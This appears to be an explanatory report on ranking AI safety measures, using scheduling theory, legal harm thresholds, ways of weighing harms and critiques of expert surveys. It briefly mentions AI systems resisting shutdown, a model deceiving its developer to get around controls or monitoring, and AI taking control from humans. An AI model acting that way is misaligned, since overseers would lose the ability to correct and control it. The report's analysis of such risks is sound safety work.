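*Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) gives a proof that extends this comparison to lists of any length. Swapping two neighbouring measures that are in the wrong order lowers the total harm without changing when the team finishes anything else. A list that no swap can improve must therefore be in order of Smith's ratio.

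They also show that a team gains nothing by interrupting one measure to work on another if it could have started any of them at the beginning. If the team in the example split its time equally, it would finish the short measure after two months and the long one after thirteen, and 8 points of harm would accumulate. Managers who want to see progress on everything at once may be tempted to split the team's time this way.

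The rule still works fairly well when managers have to guess how long a task will take. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a research project at Georgia Tech, studied jobs of uncertain length on parallel machines. It found that using each job's expected length in Smith's ratio gives nearly the best schedule. Several safety teams working in parallel face a similar problem.

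When one measure depends on another, a team should rank the two as a block. Suppose the team needs two months to set up logs and then one month to train reviewers, after which the pair removes 0.6 points a month. On their own, logs have a ratio of zero, so the plain rule would leave them until last. As a block, the two have a ratio of 0.2, which puts them ahead of the one-month measure in the earlier example. Schulz and Verschae describe Sidney's decomposition as an extension of Smith's rule to jobs that must follow one another. If measures overlap, the team should recalculate their ratios each time it finishes one.

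The rule also assumes that every threat already exists. If the threat that the short measure addresses begins only after month 13, building that measure first delays the long one without removing any harm in the meantime, and 7.8 points accumulate. If the team builds the long measure first, only 7.2 points accumulate, and the short one is still finished just in time. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* generalises Smith's rule to costs of delay that change over time, but only if the changes meet certain conditions. With a short list of measures, a developer can calculate the total for each possible order.

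### Why a slow measure may have to start first

A measure that takes years to build can be impossible to finish in time if the developer waits until it reaches the top of the list. Climate policy has the same problem, and Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte built a simple model of it. A planner wants to cut emissions of 5 billion tons a year by 75 percent by 2050 and has two options:

| Option | Cost per ton | Largest possible cut per year | Time to roll out fully |
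|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $30 | 1.5 billion tons | 25 years |
| Costly | $60 | 3.5 billion tons | 70 years |

The target requires a cut of 3.75 billion tons a year. The cheap option can supply at most 1.5 billion, so the costly one must supply the other 2.25 billion. Because the costly option's annual cut can grow by only 0.05 billion tons each year, the planner has to start it in 2006. The planner can wait until 2026 to start the cheap option. If the planner used only the cheap option until 2020, the two together could cut at most 3 billion tons a year by 2050, too little to meet the target.

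Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte chose these numbers for illustration, and the order depends on the kind of target. Here only emissions in 2050 count, so the planner saves money by putting off the cheap option. When they limited total emissions between 2000 and 2050, the costly option never came first, but under strict limits it had to start before the planner had finished rolling out the cheap one. With a limit of 175 billion tons, for example, the costly option started in 2023 and the cheap one reached its full extent in 2027.

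AI risk resembles both cases. Fraud committed with today's models adds up month by month, like total emissions, so a developer has good reason to adopt quick measures against it now. Protection against the theft of a much more dangerous model has to be ready by the time that model exists, which is more like meeting a 2050 target. If a developer expects such a model in 24 months and the protection takes 20 months to build, work has to start within four months. A filter for the same model that takes two months to build can wait until month 22. Smith's rule ignores deadlines, so it would probably put the filter first.

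A developer can start a slow measure early without neglecting quick ones. If different people do the work, it can start both at once. If the same people have to do both, it can calculate the latest starting date for the slow measure and fit quick ones in before then. When the date of the threat is uncertain, it should leave some margin.

Building something slowly can also be cheaper than building it in a rush. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) points out that retrofitting every building in a country within three months would cost far more than over three decades, because skilled workers are scarce and hiring more of them gets more expensive as the pace increases. In the paper's simulation, cutting emissions in industry at $25 a ton could be a better investment than cutting them in buildings at $15, because industry had more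 emissions to remove and was more expensive to convert.

They also compared their model with a standard one in which a planner can cut emissions immediately. In the standard model, the best first-year plan was to spend $100 billion to cut as much as 12 billion tons. In theirs, it was to spend $300 billion to cut less than 1 billion tons, since most of the benefit would come later. A developer that judges its security team by how much risk it removed this quarter would likewise undervalue early investment. Recruiting engineers and replacing hardware may remove almost no risk at first, even when a later deadline makes both essential.

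### Paying for information and later choices

Some measures remove no harm themselves but improve later decisions. Suppose a team has two twelve-month projects to complete. It knows that one will remove 0.6 points of harm a month and the other 0.1, but it can't tell which is which. If it starts with the better one, 9.6 points of harm accumulate before both are finished, compared with 15.6 if it starts with the worse one. With an even chance of each, the expected total is 12.6.

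A one-month investigation could show the team which project to build first. Delaying both projects by a month would add 0.7 points, but the team would then be sure to choose the right order. The total would be 10.3 points, which is 2.3 points lower than without the investigation, even though the investigation does not reduce risk directly. It belongs at the top of the list because the information is useless once the team has built both projects.

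By the same calculation, the team should investigate for no longer than a little over four months, because beyond that the delay would add more risk than the better order could remove. If the team would choose the same order whatever it found, even a short investigation would have no benefit.

Smith's approach has a counterpart for tests. Lenstra and Shmoys consider an inspector who checks the parts of a system one by one and stops when a part fails. The inspector should divide the time each test takes by the chance that the part will fail it, and start with the lowest result. A developer could use this rule for release checks if failing any one of them would block the release. Suppose a one-day check has a 10 percent chance of blocking the release and a ten-day check has a 40 percent chance. The developer should run the one-day check first, because testing then takes 10 days on average instead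 of 10.6. This assumes that the results are independent and that the developer doesn't need a full list of faults.

Other measures are valuable because they keep an option open. Dung and Mai recommend holding some alignment methods in reserve. Their example is AI systems resisting shutdown, which might or might not become a serious problem under current training methods. If it did, developers would benefit from having another method ready that makes resistance less likely. Research on that method might never prove useful, but a developer that waits for proof of the problem may not have time for the research.

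The ability to withdraw a model is another such option. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that users will discover a serious danger after release. The danger would cause 200 units of harm if the model stayed available and 50 if the developer withdrew it. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, so its expected harm is 20 units. One that keeps the model on its own servers could reduce that to 5, so keeping control is worth 15 units before anyone knows whether the danger exists. But if the chance that staff would notice the danger and managers would act on it is only 50 percent, the option is worth 7.5. Monitoring therefore belongs in the same bundle as the power to withdraw a model, even if it would rank low by itself.

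## Where does counting the people affected fail to measure harm from AI?

The calculations so far have used units of harm without defining them. The simplest unit is one person harmed. A developer would estimate how many people each measure would protect from harm and start with the measure that protects the most people.

Counting people has advantages. Outsiders can check a death toll against hospital records and compare the toll of a cyberattack with that of a chemical accident. Counts are also hard to manipulate. A company that chooses its own severity weights can pick ones that favour the safety measure it already wanted, but it can't easily report forty deaths as thirty. And a count gives poor and rich people equal weight, unlike an estimate of financial loss.

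### The thresholds in law

These advantages matter most in law, where companies need to know in advance what will trigger a duty. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The text, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

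- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it.

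New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds and list, according to the amended text published by the New York State Senate. The act adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. New York will not enforce the law until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that none of the main attempts so far was a statute.

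Someone still has to choose how many people must be affected for a harm to meet the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The original RAISE Act set it at 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. California and New York later halved the number of people but kept the billion-dollar threshold.

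A threshold also can't rank the risks above it. Under SB 53, a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 6 million are both catastrophic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk, and the company addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. The policy uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. One of its thresholds concerns new biological or chemical weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, which caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate. Other thresholds don't refer to a number of people. One covers sabotage by AI systems that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, and another covers automated research fast enough to upset the global balance of power.

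### When some people are harmed much more than others

Under both state laws, 51 serious injuries count as much as 51 deaths. Weighting them equally may be acceptable for deciding when a law applies, but it can badly distort a ranking of safety measures.

Take a developer that can afford only one of two measures. A privacy measure would prevent a leak of 2 million people's email addresses. A biosecurity measure would cut by 1 in 10,000 the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10 million people. The biosecurity measure therefore prevents 1,000 expected deaths:

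10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000

If the developer counts the people spared, the privacy measure wins by 2,000 to 1. Now let w be the badness of one leaked address as a fraction of the badness of one death. The privacy measure does at least as well only if

2,000,000 × w ≥ 1,000, or w ≥ 1/2,000

The developer only needs to judge whether w is above or below 1/2,000, which is roughly the average American's risk of dying on the road over four years. Few people would accept that much extra risk of death to keep an email address private, so the biosecurity measure should come first.

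The answer depends on whose addresses they are. A list of people who had written to a banned opposition group could lead to arrests and killings. If more than 1 in 2,000 of the people on it died as a result, the privacy measure would rank higher even if only deaths were counted.

The choice also depends on the estimate that the biosecurity measure cuts the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000. If the reduction were only 1 in a million, the measure would prevent 10 expected deaths, and the break-even point would fall to 1/200,000. That is about the risk of dying on the road over two weeks, which people routinely accept for small benefits, so the choice would no longer be obvious.

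### Near misses and rare disasters

A count of people harmed leaves out near misses. It would be zero for the Anthropic models that got into real outside computer systems during security tests, although a similar break-in at a hospital could kill patients.

SB 53's reporting rules have the same gap, with one exception. Developers must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report this even if nobody was hurt. A theft of weights that has hurt nobody yet does not qualify by itself, even though the thieves could use the model for years.

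A count of the people affected can miss a large risk. Suppose a developer's agents cause 40 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident that kills 50 people. The expected toll is 2 deaths a year, or 20 over a decade, but there is about a two in three chance that nobody dies in that decade. A measure that halved the number of near misses would prevent 10 expected deaths over the decade, but the benefit would most likely not appear in the casualty record.

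The developer could count near misses instead, and it would learn far more from 400 of them over the decade than from zero deaths. But the count also rises when staff get better at reporting, and the developer has to separate incidents that nearly killed someone from those that were never likely to kill anyone.

Disasters that have never happened pose the same problem. A developer can still count their victims by multiplying the possible number by the probability of the disaster, as in the biosecurity example. But this loses much of the appeal of counting, because hospital records cannot confirm a 1 in 10,000 reduction in the chance of an attack. A company that wanted a different ranking could change the probability as easily as it could change a severity weight.

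Counting expected deaths may also give large disasters too little weight. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites treat an accident that kills 100 people as tolerable only if it is 100 times less likely than one that kills 10, although being 10 times less likely would be enough to keep expected deaths equal. Defenders of the stricter rule think losing many people at once does extra damage to a community. Critics reply that each victim's death is equally bad however many others die the same day. A developer that adopted the Dutch rule would move measures against mass-casualty attacks further up its list.

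### Harm to institutions

When AI damages an institution, the number of people affected depends heavily on what counts as being affected. Suppose AI-generated false reports persuade 30,000 voters to stay at home, and this decides a close election in a country of 50 million. An analyst could reasonably count the 30,000 who were misled or the 50 million who got a different government. Counting only deaths and injuries would give zero. Even the count of 50 million doesn't show how severe the harm was, since it would be the same whether the winner changed a tax or abolished elections.

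Harm from concentrated power is harder still to count, because the damage can be done long before anyone gets hurt. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, cites an argument that AI could weaken strikes, boycotts and votes as checks on whoever controls it. Governments and companies currently depend on people to work, buy things and give their consent, but they may depend on them less if AI systems take over these roles. By the time there are victims to count, people may have lost the means to prevent the harm.

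SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover most of these harms, such as a rigged public debate or a slow shift of power. They do not fit its three kinds of conduct unless the model also evades control or commits something like a crime, and the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer that ranked measures only by how much they reduce the risks SB 53 covers would have little reason to limit how far a single customer could use its models to watch or manipulate the public.

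### Harm spread too thinly to trace

Other harms do kill people, but nobody can identify the victims. If 100 million people asked a chatbot about their medicines, and its mistakes raised each person's risk of dying that year by 1 in a million, the chatbot would cause 100 deaths a year. That is twice the number in SB 53, but the law would not apply because the deaths did not come from a single incident.

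National death statistics wouldn't reveal the problem either. If about 1 percent of the users die each year anyway, that is a million deaths, and chance alone changes the total by about a thousand from year to year. Doctors might notice a few cases in which a patient had saved the conversation, but the rest would look like ordinary deaths.

The developer can still estimate the harm. It could have pharmacists check a random sample of answers to find how often they contain dangerous errors, then multiply that rate by the number of people likely to follow the advice. This takes more effort than counting victims and gives a less certain result, but a developer that waits for identifiable victims will rank improving its medical answers far too low.

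Expert ratings may not correct the bias. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that its severity thresholds may be easier to picture for security attacks than for gradual social and economic change, which could have affected the experts' severity ratings.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Two harms can affect the same number of people and still differ in whether anyone can put them right. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can withdraw dangerous instructions that have spread across the internet.

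Human extinction would be the largest irreversible loss, and the philosopher Derek Parfit used it to show how much a count of deaths can leave out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Counting deaths gives the same answer, because with 8 billion people alive, that war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only another 80 million.

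Parfit thought that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If 1 percent of people survived, they could rebuild, and most of human history might still lie ahead. Extinction would remove that possibility. Parfit added that a person need not care about total happiness to agree, because extinction would also end science, art and moral progress.

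Many philosophers give less weight, or none, to people who might never exist. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Someone who is never born does not miss out on anything, so on this view extinction would be terrible only for the 8 billion people who died.

The view has awkward consequences. Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. If a government used up a country's resources, the people living there a century later could not complain that they were worse off, because under a different policy they would not have existed. Most people still think the government would have done something wrong. The view also makes it hard to explain why a miserable life would count against creating a person if a happy one would not count in favour.

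An intermediate position, which Johann Frick defended in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), is that humanity's survival can matter for its own sake even if there is no general reason to create more happy people. On this view, extinction would be much worse than the deaths alone, but the loss would not grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived.

This dispute could affect a developer's ranking. A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would probably leave survivors, while some researchers fear that AI systems that took control from humans might leave none. Compare two measures:

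- A misuse measure cuts by 1 in 5,000 the chance of a pandemic that kills 99 percent of people. It prevents about 1.58 million expected deaths.
- A control measure cuts by 1 in 10,000 the chance that AI systems kill everyone. It prevents 800,000.

If only people alive today count, the misuse measure is almost twice as good. At the current rate, a trillion people would be born in about 7,700 years. If they count too, and survivors of the pandemic would certainly recover, the control measure is better as long as each future person has more than about 0.8 percent of the weight of a person alive today. So a developer could doubt most of Parfit's argument and still put the control measure first.

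The assumption about recovery matters just as much. If the survivors of the pandemic had only a 50 percent chance of rebuilding, the misuse measure would also protect the future, and it would rank first whatever weight future people had. So people who disagree about the value of future lives may make more progress by asking how likely recovery is. Often they won't have to settle either question, since a measure that lowers the chance of extinction also saves people alive today and may rank first for that reason.

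### Harm to AI systems

Nobody knows whether AI systems can be harmed in a way that matters morally. If they can, it is unclear what to count. A company may train one model, run it on thousands of chips and use it for millions of conversations in a day. If the model could suffer, there might be one victim if we count models, or millions if we count conversations.

Counting the people affected leaves out harm to AI systems and animals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm on its scale included AI systems as possible victims. The study had the experts adapt the column for human and civil rights, which they found hard, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The paper leaves these results out of its main charts and warns readers not to take the low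 ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. It also says the study probably undercounts harm to animals.

A developer can at least list possible effects on AI systems separately and mark them as unknown rather than zero. If two measures protected people equally well and cost the same, it could then choose the one less likely to harm the model.

### Putting different harms on one scale

The scale in the expert survey is an attempt to solve most of these problems at once. It has five levels of severity, with a description for each of the ten areas of harm, so that experts could rate a privacy breach and a lethal attack in the same way. Four of the areas show how it works at the upper levels:

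| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
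| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

This includes harm to institutions, which a casualty count leaves out. But each row implies that its entries are about equally bad, which the researchers themselves doubt. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, a regime that nobody can remove, might belong in the same row as more than 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

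A difference of that size can reverse a ranking. Suppose one measure lowers the chance of lock-in by 0.1 percentage points and another lowers the chance of a million deaths by 1 point. The second measure is ten times as valuable if the two outcomes are equally bad, but the first is ten times as valuable if lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths.

The thresholds also imply different values for a life. The upper end of level 3 pairs $100 million with 99 casualties, or about $1 million each. The upper end of level 4 pairs $10 billion with 1 million deaths, or $10,000 each. SB 53's thresholds work out to about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. Anyone who uses the survey's or SB 53's thresholds to trade money against deaths is putting a price on life, although the survey's researchers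 and California's legislators did not intend to set one.

Level 5 also has no upper limit. An event that kills 2 million people is on the same level as one that kills 8 billion, so a measure that turned the larger disaster into the smaller one would get no credit. A financial loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between levels, because the researchers raised the minimum for a catastrophic loss to $100 billion after tests with six experts showed that some AI-related risks may already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

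The survey's average severity scores on the scale from 1 to 5 are unsuitable for comparing measures, because a step from one level to the next can mean thousands of times as much harm but counts as only one point. In the earlier example, a leak of 2 million email addresses would be at level 4 because it affects more than a million people. Preventing it would reduce the harm to level 1, a gain of 3 points. Reducing the chance of a level 5 attack by 1 in 10,000 would gain only 0.0004 points. Preventing the leak would therefore score 7,500 times higher, an even larger margin than from counting the people affected.

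The researchers built the scale to compare broad risks, not to choose between safety measures, so these limits don't make the survey worthless. They argue that they needed some common scale and adapted the best ones they could find. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever area was easiest to quantify, such as money, so a high rating doesn't mean that the experts expected a million deaths. The researchers suggest a separate study in which experts would agree on what should count as equally severe.

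### Other ways to compare harms

The *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) define the severity of a harm by its scale (how serious it is for each person), its scope (how many people it affects), and whether anyone can restore the victims to their earlier position. A mass leak of email addresses has wide scope but small scale, and the owners can get new addresses. The attack that kills 10 million is extreme on all three. Under the principles, companies that cannot do everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. This is a good argument for developers to protect model weights before a theft.

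This approach has no formula for combining the three judgements, and it puts severity ahead of likelihood. Using it, a developer could conclude that preventing mass-casualty attacks comes first, but couldn't tell whether a 1 in 10,000 reduction in their probability is worth more than a 50 percent reduction in fraud. The principles also deal with human rights, so they offer little help with people who may never exist or with AI systems.

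Health economists use a more precise unit, the health-adjusted life year. It combines the years of life that people lose with the years they spend in poor health, weighted by how bad the condition is. If the average victim of the attack would have lived another 40 years, a leaked address would have to be as bad as losing about a week of healthy life for the privacy measure to prevent as much harm as the measure against the attack. The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures ill health worldwide, gives mild anxiety a weight of 0.03. At that weight, all 2 million people would have to suffer mild anxiety for eight months.

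Life years handle unequal severity very well when the harm is to health. They leave out stolen savings, lost rights and rigged elections, except where these make people ill. They also give less weight to saving an old person than a young one, and many people with disabilities object to weights that count a year of their lives as less than a year of someone else's.

A developer could also score each measure separately on deaths, money, privacy, democratic institutions and other harms, instead of combining them. Readers can then see what they would give up by choosing one measure over another. If one measure does at least as well as another on every score and costs no more, the developer can drop the weaker measure without choosing any weights. But this will seldom produce a full ranking. If ten scores were independent, the chance that one of two measures would be better on all ten would be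 1 in 512.

For the pairs that remain, the developer can calculate a break-even weight, as with the email addresses. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is far above or below the break-even point, which often settles the comparison. The method is harder to use when measures affect many kinds of harm, because each extra kind adds another weight.

Counting the people affected also can't resolve disagreements about values. Suppose one measure would prevent 200 expected deaths, and another would reduce the chance of an authoritarian takeover in a country of 50 million people by 0.1 percentage points. The measures are equally good if the takeover would be as bad as 200,000 deaths, or 1 death for every 250 inhabitants. Some thoughtful people would put the harm well above that, and others well below it.

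In such a case the developer has to make a choice that data cannot settle, and this is where it has the most freedom to bend the result. It can limit that freedom by writing down its weights before estimating each measure's effect, and by publishing the break-even point with its decision. Outsiders can then see which judgement about harm the ranking depends on, even if they disagree with it.

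## What do experts say when asked which measures work?

Once a developer has decided how to weigh different harms, it needs to know how much each measure would reduce them. One way to find out is to ask experts. Surveys run since 2023 are useful for listing candidate measures, but the wording of their questions makes them a poor guide to which measure should come first.

### Which measures experts favour

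*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports an early survey of 76 experts on 27 measures and four risks. The risks were disruption of critical sectors such as power and communications; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful discrimination. For each measure and risk, the experts rated their agreement that the measure would effectively reduce the risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could also answer that they didn't know, or that the science was not yet ready. Each expert then chose the combination of ten measures they thought would reduce the risks most.

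The table shows ten of the 27 measures. Agreement includes "somewhat" and "strongly" agree. The range runs from the risk with the lowest agreement to the one with the highest.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective | Experts who put it in their ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 55% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 53% |
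| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | 64% |
| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 66–82% | 39% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 42% |
| Ban on high-stakes uses | 41–61% | 46% |
| Advanced information security | 36–66% | 41% |
| Training models to be harmless | 37–51% | 17% |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 32–46% | 18% |
| Unlearning | 16–50% | 9% |

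Many experts compared incident reporting to the systems that work well in aviation, though one warned that it could produce too much information to handle. They valued audits for an outsider's unbiased view, but pointed out that auditors have no standard tests. Several doubted risk assessments that companies do on themselves, since a company has an interest in releasing its model.

Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, scored lowest. Experts called it immature and worried that people could recover the knowledge. But its score was low partly because 25 to 30 percent of experts said they didn't know whether it would work. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, half of all experts agreed that unlearning would be effective, or about two thirds of those who didn't answer "I don't know".

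Three of the six authors, including the lead author, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. The others are at the university KU Leuven, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research institute) and Stanford University. The paper recommends that regulators require incident reporting and independent audits. Its authors chose both the measures and the people they invited, so their affiliations may have influenced the results. However, many of the favoured measures overlap with voluntary promises that leading AI companies had already made.

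### Agreement and effect

A high rate of agreement means that many experts expect a measure to help, but it doesn't show how much help they expect. Suppose 100 experts consider two measures. All of them think the first would cut a risk by 5 percent. Sixty think the second would cut it by half, and forty think it would do nothing. The first measure gets 100 percent agreement and the second gets 60 percent, although on average the experts expect the second to cut the risk by 30 percent, six times as much as the first.

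The experts also weren't told which measures the developer already had. One expert could therefore rate a filter as the developer's first safeguard, while another rated the same filter as an addition to three others.

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This kept the experts from rating the same measure differently because they disagreed about politics. But it favours measures that depend on somebody else to act, such as the three with the highest ratings, which all produce information. Suppose an audit has a 50 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If a regulator blocks the release until the developer fixes whatever the auditors find, the audit removes half the risk from such flaws. If the developer's managers can choose whether to act and do so on one finding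 in five, it removes only 10 percent.

Specialised measures were also at a disadvantage. The paper names eight priority measures, each of which had the agreement of more than half the experts for every one of the four risks. Advanced information security did not qualify because it reached 66 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but only 36 percent for discrimination, which it is not meant to reduce. This rule favours a measure that helps slightly with all four risks over one that greatly reduces a single catastrophic risk and does nothing for the others. The list of risks also had no separate entry for AI systems that act against their developer's wishes, so a measure aimed at those had little chance to score well.

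### Choosing ten measures at once

The question about combinations comes closer to measuring marginal risk reduction, because experts can choose only ten of the 27 measures. An expert who has already chosen outside audits can consider whether another form of outside scrutiny would add enough to justify using one of the nine remaining choices. Experts choosing at random would pick each measure 37 percent of the time, which provides a baseline for the results.

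Some measures did much better on one question than on the other. Between 66 and 82 percent of experts agreed that advanced access for vetted outside researchers would be effective, but only 39 percent included it in their combination of ten measures, barely more than chance would predict. Far fewer agreed that a ban on high-stakes uses would be effective, yet it appeared in 46 percent of the combinations. We would expect this if researcher access overlaps with audits while a ban does something the other measures don't. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a measure may contribute less when combined with others, but they caution that the survey was complex and that the experts may have answered inconsistently.

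Even this question doesn't produce a ranking that a developer could follow. The experts did not order their ten choices, so the results don't show which measure to adopt first. A policy that protects whistleblowers and a limit on what the model can do each take up one choice, although one may cost a hundred times as much as the other. The only question the experts answered about feasibility was whether the science was ready, and for each measure at least 91 percent accepted that it was.

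Counting how often experts choose each measure can also hide what they want. Suppose 90 percent of them want exactly one of three similar measures and split evenly among the three. Each would then appear in only 30 percent of the combinations, below the level of chance, and a developer that adopted the ten most popular measures would probably leave out all three. A developer that looked at whole combinations would see that nearly everyone wanted one of the three.

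### Who answers, and whether they agree with everything

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI, reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 experts contacted, 51 replied. They rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. *New Survey*, the researchers' summary of the results, reports "overwhelming support" for many practices, including audits, risk assessments and tests for dangerous abilities.

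The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators review the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated it highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second review. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first evaluator wrote that the survey probably over-represented people who already worry about safety, and that it is hard to tell what agreement in the abstract means for what companies can put into practice.

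Broad agreement can help a government judge whether a rule would meet expert opposition, but it is close to useless for ranking measures, because when nearly everyone supports nearly everything, a few people determine the order. With 51 respondents, a practice with 96 percent support has only three more supporters than one with 90 percent. The 2024 survey has the same weakness near the top of its ranking. For critical sectors, risk assessment before release finished ahead of outside audits by two experts out of 76.

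Over-representing people who worry about safety may distort a ranking because they may prefer different measures than other experts do. If they only rated every measure higher, the ranking would change little. In the 2024 survey, about 59 percent of the AI safety specialists included releasing powerful models in stages in their ten, compared with about 30 percent of the other experts. Only about 7 percent of the specialists included risk assessment before a company starts developing a model, compared with about 51 percent of the others. The overall shares, 41 percent for staged release and 34 percent for early risk assessment, therefore depend on how many experts from each group replied. With fewer AI safety specialists, early risk assessment would have ranked above staged release.

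Uuk and colleagues heard from only six of the roughly 52 industry experts they invited, a response rate of about 12 percent, compared with about 29 percent among experts from non-profits. People who work in AI companies may have their own reasons to play down the need for safety measures, but they are also most likely to know what a measure would cost and what is already in place.

### With and without an unspecified package

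*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, asked experts to estimate harm both with and without safety efforts. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 risks.

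For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points across the five severity levels to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no added AI-specific measures, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with practical, cost-effective ones.

In the second scenario, the average severity of every risk was around 0.4 to 0.5 points lower, and the number of risks with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. Those five were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The table gives the estimated chance of catastrophe for four of the risks.

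| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The drop from 18 risks to 5 makes the underlying changes look larger than they were. False information started at 12.8 percent, so a fall of three percentage points took it below the 10 percent cutoff for the list. The researchers describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could have moved some risks across it.

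A bigger problem for ranking measures is that nobody specified the mitigations. Even if every expert had imagined the same package of audits, filters and weight security, the fall of almost 10 points for dangerous capabilities would not show how much each measure contributed. Audits could account for 8 of those points and the other two measures for the rest, or filters could account for 8. A developer would start with audits in the first case and filters in the second.

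The researchers acknowledge that the experts probably didn't imagine the same package. One expert may have pictured an international treaty and another better filters. The researchers kept the description short because a more specific one, such as a percentage of national income, might have made the experts focus on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. Experts could clear up some misunderstandings by reading other people's answers in later rounds, but they still wouldn't know which measures to assume.

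The researchers say they left open which mitigations would work and how tractable each risk is, and they propose a separate Delphi study on those questions.

### A question that measures marginal benefit

A better question could build on the Delphi study's two scenarios. The researchers would need to describe one developer, list the measures it already has, make one named measure the only difference between the scenarios, and state that measure's cost.

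For example, suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs one output filter. Experts put the probability that a paid outside team, given 40 hours, will get the model to produce instructions it should withhold at 40 percent. They estimate that five engineers could lower this to 30 percent by spending three months adding an input filter, and that two engineers could lower it to 35 percent in the same time by improving the refusal training. The filter removes 2 percentage points per engineer and the training 2.5, so the developer should improve the training first. Then it should ask the experts about the filter again, with the better training in place. Engineers who have built such measures should estimate how many people and how much time each one needs, since experts on weapons or elections are unlikely to know.

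Each expert should estimate the risk both with and without the measure. If a pessimist thinks a measure would lower a risk from 20 to 15 percent and an optimist thinks it would lower the risk from 2 to 1.5 percent, they agree that it would remove a quarter of the risk. If the pessimist had estimated only the risk with the measure and the optimist only the risk without it, the measure would appear to raise the risk from 2 to 15 percent.

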